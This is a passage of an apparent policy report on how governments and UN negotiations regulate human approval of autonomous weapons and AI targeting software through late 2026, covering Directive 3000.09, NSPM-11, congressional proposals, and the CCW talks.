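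Finally, an overseer needs **records of harm**, because some mistakes become apparent only after a strike. The Pentagon's ability to compile them is in doubt. Salon's *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the department's inspector general described its civilian-protection efforts as largely "inactive". Ten Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth in July why the department had not cooperated with the inspector general's inquiry. If few people investigate civilian deaths, a low number of recorded mistakes may only reflect the lack of investigation. The records should link each confirmed death to the nomination that led to the strike, so that an auditor can see what evidence the reviewer had and how long they spent on it.

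## 2023 to December 2026: How governments changed their rules on human approval

The Department of Defense's main rule on human judgment is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version. It requires semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers how weapons are designed and tested, but not how carefully officers review target nominations.

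### What the directive requires of a weapon

A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. Drones sent over a valley for an hour may therefore keep attacking after jamming cuts their radio link, but they must stop when the hour is up because no operator can send them new instructions.

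The directive also requires realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, displays that trained operators can understand, and clear procedures for switching functions off. Developers must reduce the probability of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels," which need not be the lowest possible, while keeping the weapon effective. Officials decide which levels are acceptable.

Autonomous weapons also need a senior review unless they qualify for an exemption. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. It needs a second approval before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.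 The deputy defence secretary can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need.

The table applies the rules to some invented systems. "Materiel" means equipment, as opposed to people.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that steers itself into a tank the pilot selected | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a staffed base | No | Local defence against materiel |
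| The same gun, set to fire at people near the fence | Yes | People are not materiel |
| Drone that searches a valley for any rocket launcher | Yes | Selects its own targets |
| Jammer that disables enemy drones by itself, without lethal or physical force | No | Non-lethal and aimed at materiel |
| Software that ranks 1,000 sites for attack | No | Not a weapon, so the directive does not apply |

The exemption for local defence would probably cover a supervised Patriot battery firing at missiles, although such batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

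The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide developers through the review. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision turned a vague review into a usable procedure without imposing any major new limits. It is unclear whether anyone had used the old procedure. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, an official said he could not comment "on individual weapons systems". If there were no reviews, the Pentagon may have built no weapon that needed one, or developers may have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions.

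### Why targeting software falls outside the directive

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. The Maven Smart System is not a weapon, so it needs no senior review, even if it proposes every target in a war. The missiles that attack those targets don't need review either, because they count as semi-autonomous when a person has selected each target.

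A senior review of the Tomahawk missiles that hit the Minab school, for example, would not have examined the age of the target database or how long officers had to check it. The directive was written for a machine that makes a decision people used to make, and it assumes that a target selected by a person has received a person's judgment.

A memo the Pentagon circulated in 2021 covers some of this gap. Its six tenets of responsible AI call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on how ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically, had applied this guidance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would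 keep monitoring their system after deployment.

Ten officials' answers cannot show how common these gaps are among the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. In 2023, the office that teaches the guidelines across the department was authorised to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts and was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the shortage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are only a memo, not a formal instruction.

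### Legal reviews of software that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the armed forces buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Each state reviews its own weapons, and governments rarely publish the results. Because "means or method" is broader than "weapon", a state could also use Article 36 to review software that nominates targets.

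Software may behave differently after every update, whereas a lawyer who reviews a new bullet can assume that the bullets soldiers fire will behave like the ones tested. American troops helping Ukraine sometimes had their detectors retrained overnight. An update that finds more launchers under camouflage nets may also mistake more farm machinery for launchers.

Small tests can easily miss such a change. Suppose an update doubles the rate at which a drone mistakes civilian lorries for military ones, from 1% to 2%. A test with 100 civilian lorries would produce about one mistake before the update and two after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 lorries, there would be about 100 mistakes before and 200 after, and the increase would be obvious. Testers therefore need to test every version on a large collection of images that the developers have not used for training.

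Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the original approval. Smaller changes need only tests showing that critical safety features still work. Because the latest version is compared with the one officials approved, minor updates that together make a substantial difference should still lead to a new review. But this works only if somebody keeps the original version and makes the comparison.

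In September 2026 Pete Hegseth called for much faster legal reviews of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. The reviews should take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

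Sharing test results between services makes sense, because a second identical test adds little. The ten-day limit fits less well with frequent updates. If a developer changes the software every week, even a ten-day review will end after the next version is out. Lawyers could instead approve limits, such as the types of target and the places of use, and engineers could change the software within those limits as long as it keeps passing the tests.

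### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported on it in June, in an article carried by NDTV. In the doctrine, the Pentagon describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning a person initiates each action. It expects these to evolve into "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

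These passages are in a new chapter on the future of targeting. They do not authorise any particular weapon, and an autonomous weapon would still have to comply with Directive 3000.09, which already allows such weapons. The doctrine does change what planners should expect to become normal. The word "actions" is vague and could cover anything from requesting a satellite image to launching a missile.

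If it does include attacks, the change from approval to monitoring means that attacks an overloaded officer has no time to examine will go ahead instead of waiting or lapsing. For example, if software proposes 1,000 attacks an hour and one officer monitors them, the officer has 3.6 seconds for each, and most will go ahead unexamined. An army can reduce this risk by limiting how many attacks the software may start per hour, or by requiring approval for certain targets, such as buildings.

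The same document acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them. An appendix warns that automation cannot replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for complying with the law whatever tool they use. The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a years-long process, so they were probably not a reaction to the war against Iran, which had begun only weeks earlier.

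### An order to rewrite the directive within 90 days

President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required yearly reviews of the directive after that. The update must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy of speeding up AI adoption and removing unnecessary barriers to its use.

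That policy requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. A drone that an officer can call off after it has begun an attack would meet this definition. The memorandum holds commanders accountable for upholding civil liberties and other legal protections, but does not require a person to approve each attack. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the campaign group EPIC accused the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

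The deadline passed without a published update. The Russian outlet RTVI, citing The Washington Post, reported that none had appeared by the end of September, and there was still no public sign of one in early December. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version. The Pentagon could have finished an update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never become public.

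A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it allows autonomous weapons that pass review or qualify for an exemption. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already noted that the 2012 version did not require one either. The official may have meant that someone always activates the weapon, which is a much weaker promise.

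Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS he was not very worried about an update, because armed forces want reliable weapons. That gives them a stronger reason to test whether a missile hits what it is aimed at than whether the target was correctly identified, because a missile can work reliably and still destroy the wrong building. But Horowitz saw a role for Congress in passing a law that puts people at the centre of decisions to use force. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had asked Hegseth what the department was considering for the update, but had not received a reply when NOTUS published its article.

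An update could also clarify the existing rules. Just Security showed that they don't make clear whether a drone swarm may pursue tanks that scatter after an operator has selected their formation. A time limit on the selection, or a requirement to confirm it when the formation breaks up, would settle this without changing the rest of the directive.

### A separate command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would become the 12th American combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service would also set up its own component.

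The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. Under the memo, officials must consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should start operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command must be authorised by law, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

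The new command's approved mission is to bring scattered drone programmes together and build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The published wording does not change who may approve an attack. Under the 2023 directive, combatant commanders need specific approval to use any weapon not covered by the exemptions, and the same rule would apply to the new commander. That officer would have the difficult task of fielding drones quickly while stopping troops from using them in ways that need a slower review.

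### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy, would make much of the directive permanent. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that it would write the review process for autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon could then no longer abolish the review by rewriting the directive. The committee approved the text on 10 June. Most of it came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it.

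The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it somewhat more specific. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Investigators could use these records to learn why a weapon chose a particular vehicle. A drone built to keep operating after its link is jammed might not meet the requirement for intervention, because nobody could then intervene. That would depend largely on whether the Pentagon could treat a preset time limit as a substitute.

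The Senate text goes beyond the directive in some other respects:

- It would forbid planning attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgment, which could bring software like Maven under the law for the first time.
- It would create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require the Pentagon to share details of its safety tests with Congress.
- It would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, as Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

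The text does not specify how much time or evidence a reviewer needs, so brief approvals could still comply. The Pentagon's operational testing office would also be responsible for the tests, but the administration wants to cut its budget by two-thirds. The committee does not oppose autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The House committee's shorter version requires the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the decisions to the department. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that new technology may make any detailed rule outdated within six months. This is a stronger argument against writing technical standards into law than against requiring records or a report after a failure, which would be useful with any technology.

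The two chambers had not agreed on a final bill by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. The main disputes were about the size of the defence budget and the war with Iran, not AI. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill and defence spending at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Democrats had won control of both chambers, and any bill the old Congress does not pass lapses when the new one takes over in January 2027.

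### Britain and other NATO members

American allies follow the same law of armed conflict but describe the human role differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three policy wordings used by Australia's coalition partners. Britain's, from a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy, is "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean either supervising the weapon while it operates or setting limits beforehand.

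Britain is also trying to shorten its targeting cycle. In May 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced more than £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, due in 2027, which would let a sensor on a ship or satellite pass a target to an aircraft, drone or cyber unit. Asgard is the British Army's programme for connecting sensors, software and weapons in this way, and the Army tested a prototype in Estonia the same month. The ministry later awarded more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems, according to Computer Weekly.

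Slides obtained by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, summarise the intended approach as "autonomous by default, human by exception". The ministry's established position is that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. The two are compatible if software routes images and matches weapons to targets by default while a person still approves every attack. Even if the slogan also covered the attacks themselves, the ministry could argue that limits set beforehand count as human involvement under its 2022 policy. The slides show what planners wanted, but not how British forces select targets today.

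British rules cover targeting software more directly than Directive 3000.09 does. Since November 2024, the Ministry of Defence has had a directive on dependable AI that applies throughout defence, whether or not a system is a weapon. Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I and has published a description of how its lawyers review weapons, but not their findings on particular weapons.

In 2021 France's defence ethics committee advised the government to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but to permit weapons with some autonomous functions that remain under human command. NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI the same year, including accountability and the ability to switch a system off, but left each member to apply them. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. NATO's members therefore had no common rule on how long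 a person must spend on each target nomination when the alliance bought the Maven Smart System for shared use in 2025.

### China's plans and purchases

China's official texts describe its ambitions for military AI more clearly than any rule on human approval. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", meaning war in which AI shapes both weapons and command. The Pentagon's 2022 report on China's military described a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, which would use big data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's forces and direct strikes at them. The concept resembles American plans for connecting sensors and weapons, but it does not prove that China has built such a network.

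Purchasing records are better evidence of what the armed forces want to buy. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. The purchases included autonomous vehicles and tools for analysing intelligence and supporting commanders' decisions. A contract shows that a unit ordered a product, but not that it worked or that troops relied on it. The records also omit secret purchases.

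Performance claims need the same caution. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a system based on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. The claim concerns a research system, and the speed doesn't show whether its assessments were good.

Chinese specialists have also raised doubts about military AI. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles and found worries about poor data, vulnerable networks and the difficulty of testing AI and trusting its results. The specialists may have wanted funding for their own fields, but they had little reason to make China look weaker than it was. The best-documented Chinese system in use is the policing platform in Xinjiang, where officials rather than soldiers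 act on the software's suggestions.

### Who may start an attack, and who checks

The table compares public rules, which may differ from what each country's forces do.

| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start an attack | An operator, or an autonomous weapon that has passed review or is exempt | An operator, or a weapon within limits that people have set | No detailed public rule |
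| Who reviews a weapon | Lawyers, plus senior officials for autonomous weapons that are not exempt | Government lawyers, under Article 36 | The state, under Article 36, by a procedure it has not described in detail |
| Rules for targeting software | Responsible AI tenets in a memo | General directive on AI in defence | No detailed public rule |
| What is public | The 2023 directive, but not the April 2026 doctrine | General policies and the review procedure | Broad doctrine and some purchasing records |

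China has been a party to Additional Protocol I since 1983, so unlike the United States, it has a treaty duty to review new weapons. But the American procedure is far easier to examine, because outsiders can read the exemptions in Directive 3000.09 and work out which weapons do not need senior review. The United States may look more permissive than China partly because it has published more of its rules. None of the three governments routinely publishes how long its officers spend on a target nomination or how many they reject.

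## 2013 to November 2026: International negotiations and the positions of states

States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013. A treaty would bind several armed forces at once and would be harder to change than national rules, which a government can rewrite on its own. By the end of November 2026, states had agreed on a working definition and a list of measures, but not on whether these should become binding law. The talks did not cover most software that nominates targets for a person to approve.

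### From informal meetings to a list of principles

In spring 2013 Christof Heyns, an independent expert who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, urged governments to halt work on lethal autonomous robots until they agreed on rules. That November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up the subject. The CCW is a framework to which states add protocols on particular types of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. Its parties, now numbering 128, decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal.

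Experts met informally for three years. In December 2016 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which every party may join, according to the UN's *Final report* (2017). In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these, international humanitarian law applies to all weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and weapons should not be treated as if they were human. The principles did not define an autonomous weapon or ban anything.

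The group's 2023 report was more specific, saying that states should limit the types of target a weapon may attack and the duration and scope of its operations, and should not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Later that year the parties asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a voluntary code, so opponents of a treaty could take part without committing to one.

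### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, led 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that his draft was good enough to start negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A group of African states joined the call in March 2026. By September, 76 states supported it, including 70 of the CCW's parties (55%).

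The group formally adopted its report on Friday 4 September, but the talks ended in the early hours of Saturday. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that keeps a meeting officially on its last day.

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes this definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

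According to an automatic UN transcript, the chair stated for the record that he understood this wording to refer to what a system can do, rather than what its designers built it for. A gun designed to stop missiles could therefore fall under the definition if it can also select and shoot down a crewed aircraft by itself.

The definition excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the timing and either a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that such a group is a particular formation those people have identified. A category such as "rocket launchers" does not count, because the weapon then identifies which objects belong to it. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction. Like the directive, the chair's explanation leaves open what a drone may do if the selected formation scatters.

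The other elements concern how people use such weapons. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the UN documents, lists the main ones:

- Forces must operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and control.
- They should set appropriate limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area.
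- Where feasible, someone should be able to stop or disable the weapon.
- States should guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias.
- Responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

The report also restates the existing rule against weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The ICRC noted that the group had confirmed general principles without agreeing on specific prohibitions or restrictions. A ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict had wide support but is not in the final text.

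### What delegations removed

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and some other states for weakening the text. The final version omits references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to humanitarian law, while earlier drafts covered international law as a whole. It therefore leaves out human rights law, which matters most when police or border guards use such weapons outside an armed conflict.

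Consensus can remove a rule that most delegations would accept. In the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the final week, the chair explains that some delegations rejected the word "shall" in a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters because it sounded like a treaty. But changing it to "should" might have weakened duties that states already have, so he deleted the paragraph and left it for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the text.

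The surviving duties may also mean different things to different states. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" refers only to obligations a state already has. It also stated that "control and human judgment" does not set a new legal standard or require constant human control over a weapon. Turkish and Austrian commanders could therefore follow the same text but give operators very different powers.

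### The October vote

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, so no single country can block them. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, including China's. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but by 2025 it had switched to opposing such resolutions.

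A committee vote is a recommendation to the full Assembly, which normally votes on such drafts in December. The Assembly had not yet voted when the CCW's Review Conference ended on 21 November. Even a resolution adopted by the full Assembly would not oblige the CCW's parties to negotiate.

The 163 votes also overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution called for "an instrument" and a state could vote for it while preferring a voluntary code. During the Review Conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* cites Reuters for a similar figure of "around 100". Roughly half of the UN's 193 members therefore wanted a treaty, and many more were willing to negotiate some kind of instrument.

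### What governments want and why

**Treaty supporters.** Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol within a fixed time. They argued that states should settle the remaining disputes during the negotiations rather than discuss them again first. Austria wants to avoid "a myriad of national approaches", which it fears could undermine the law. The UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, as reported in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

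The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target humans directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, according to its 2026 working paper. An autonomous drone could still attack a tank, but not a farmer's pickup that soldiers use to carry ammunition. A soldier could lawfully attack the pickup today, so the proposal would go beyond existing law. The drone would not need to determine how people are using a vehicle.

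The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that a non-binding text would be best because governments could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also said that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if forces use them properly, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal restrictions. A voluntary text does have the advantage of speed, since ratifying a protocol can take years, but a government can abandon it just as quickly.

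Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and that autonomous weapons have big advantages under humanitarian law. It accepted that humans must control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how. The source for these remarks is an automatic transcript, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Israel has likewise argued that existing law is enough and that autonomy may help forces comply with it. Both governments are developing or using such weapons, so they have an interest in avoiding limits, though that does not make their legal arguments wrong.

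China supports "continuous development of rules" within the CCW but wants every party to agree to any new mandate. In 2018 it told the parties that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its narrow definition covered only weapons that cannot be stopped once activated and can expand their abilities beyond what people expect. Russia's V2U drones without modems might meet the first condition, but there is no public evidence that they meet the second. A ban with that definition would therefore require China to give up very little.

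**India** has called a binding treaty premature and prefers to keep discussions in the CCW. It voted against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution, partly because it feared a process parallel to the CCW, but was not among the five opponents in 2026. India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which told the Review Conference that a binding instrument was urgent, so the group's statement does not reflect the views of all its members.

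The European Union's common position is that humans must decide whether to use lethal force and remain accountable for it. EU members agree less about what form the rules should take. Austria, Belgium and Ireland sponsored the proposal to negotiate. France was satisfied with the expert group's text in September but stressed that it was not a treaty. Japan, an American ally, said in 2024 that it wanted "effective rules" rather than binding ones, with all the relevant military powers taking part.

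Ukraine has been less prominent in the treaty debate, although the outcome could affect it more than most states. The September definition would probably exclude drones that finish an attack on a vehicle the pilot selected, but it would cover a drone that searches for a target after losing its radio link. Ukraine might then have to obey limits that Russia could ignore if it stayed outside the treaty. Ukraine can more easily support human responsibility, and in February 2026 it endorsed a non-binding declaration supporting that principle.

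### The mandate to "elaborate" an instrument

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Delegations could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure, but they endorsed the September elements and gave the expert group two more years. The table compares the decision with the proposals that 日本時事新聞 found in the conference papers.

| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meetings |
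|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose nature remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Under the new mandate, the group must set out by consensus how humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. It must also consider whether that law needs further development and recommend what legal form the result should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet in March and August 2027 and report to the parties in 2028.

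Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties used "elaborate" in the mandate instead. Diplomats who draft a text line by line and need everyone's agreement are still negotiating, but the wording lets governments that oppose a treaty say they never agreed to negotiate one.

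Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said the path to binding rules was still open, as Anews reported. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, described the result as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

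Nakamitsu is right that the group has a bigger task than before, since it must now write an instrument and not just a list of elements. It will have 20 days of meetings to do so, and the seven states wanted more than that for 2027 alone. The consensus rule is a greater obstacle than the schedule, because the United States or Russia can block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as either could have in 2026. Unless their positions change, a voluntary text or another extension is more likely.

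### Negotiating without the largest powers

Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for the treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No opponent had a veto in those talks. The General Assembly can also adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after three countries had blocked consensus.

Opponents of this route point out that a treaty without the main military powers would leave their weapons unregulated. A CCW protocol may have the same weakness, because it binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, for example, 111 states had joined the protocol on blinding lasers. A military power could therefore let the parties adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons and never join it.

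A treaty may also influence states outside it by making a weapon harder to sell or to justify publicly. The record is mixed. Many governments have destroyed their landmines, but several European countries near Russia announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared an attack. A ban on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure if an enemy's drones were winning battles.

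### Does existing law suffice?

The claim that existing law suffices is partly correct, because the law already prohibits commanders from attacking civilians or attacking indiscriminately, even when software chose the target. If the UN fact-finding mission is right that American forces failed to take feasible precautions at Minab, the strike broke existing rules, and a new treaty would not help if an attacker ignored it too.

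The existing rules leave a lot undecided about autonomous weapons. Suppose one army releases a drone for 20 minutes over four square kilometres of empty desert, and another releases the same drone for 12 hours over 400 square kilometres of farmland. Both commanders claim to have taken every feasible precaution. The second attack looks much harder to justify, but humanitarian law sets no maximum time or area. A court might decide whether the attack was lawful only after the drone had killed someone.

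The September text would not settle it either, because "appropriate" limits are also open to interpretation. Rules would help only if they were specific. For example, they could set a maximum search time for certain surroundings, or require a commander to record the limits and the reasons for them before launch.

States also disagree about what existing law requires. Türkiye, like the United States, has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it told the expert group that it accepted legal reviews of weapons only as far as its own obligations required them. So two governments that say existing law is enough may mean different laws. A common protocol could reduce such differences, but only among states that joined it without reservations on the disputed points.

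The ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for a specific rule on autonomous weapons. General law already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but in 1995 states agreed on a separate ban before any army had used such lasers in war. That ban was easier to write than one on autonomy would be, because the lasers had a narrow purpose and few armies depended on them. Engineers can add autonomy to many weapons, including some that already protect ships and bases. These differences are a good reason to ban particular uses, such as attacks on people, and regulate the rest, as the ICRC proposes, rather than to have no specific rules.

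### Targeting software is mostly outside the talks

The table applies the September definition to systems used in recent years.

| System | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| V2U drone searching an area with no radio link | Yes | The drone selects a target after launch |
| Patriot battery in auto-fire mode | Probably | It can launch an attack on a crewed aircraft by itself |
| Drone that follows a vehicle the pilot selected | Probably not | The pilot chose the vehicle and when to attack |
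| Maven, followed by a strike that a commander approved | No | A person chose the target and the time |
| Lavender, with a 20-second check | No | An officer approved each person |
| China's policing platform in Xinjiang | No | Its output leads to detention, not an attack |

These results do not depend on how carefully the officer checked. The Minab strike would probably also have fallen outside the definition, even if every reviewer had trusted Maven's list without checking it.

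Analysis software may be an exception when it feeds information to an autonomous weapon, because it could then count as part of a weapon system. Earlier drafts covered only technology "functionally integrated" with a weapon, but the final version covers components "operating together". The two phrases mean the same thing, according to In den Bosch. Sari doubts this, because sensors and analysis software in a network may work with a weapon in a looser combination that changes from one attack to the next.

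Suppose a platform sends a launcher's position to a commander in the morning, and the commander orders a missile strike. In the afternoon it sends the same kind of data to drones that choose their own targets. On Sari's reading, the platform might be part of an autonomous weapon system only in the afternoon. It could then need a legal review as a weapon, at least in states that have joined Additional Protocol I. Sari says it is unclear whether the delegations intended this.

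There are practical reasons to keep decision support out of a weapons treaty. The same program may rank targets, plan supply routes and summarise news reports, and a definition broad enough to cover the first use could cover the others too. Including decision support would also give opponents of the treaty another reason to delay. But leaving it out would let an army avoid the rules by adding a person who presses "confirm", even if that person has no time to examine the target.

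### Declarations on military AI

Several voluntary agreements do cover such software. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. It applies to military AI in general, including decision support. Under the declaration, endorsing states should have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their working lives, and train personnel to avoid automation bias.

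These commitments address the right problems. At Minab, for example, training might have taught staff not to expect Maven to flag stale data. However, the declaration is not binding, and no outside body checks whether states follow it. China, Russia and India have not endorsed it. The United States, which launched it, has since cut its civilian-protection staff, which suggests that the declaration does little to constrain a government that changes its priorities.

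A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, began in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed its first call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, according to Reuters. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

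The A Coruña declaration contains 20 principles, which include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. It also encourages states to share information about national oversight where security allows. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but fear falling behind an adversary that accepts none. Fewer states signed as the texts became more detailed, which fits that explanation, though the change of government in Washington probably also contributed to the drop.

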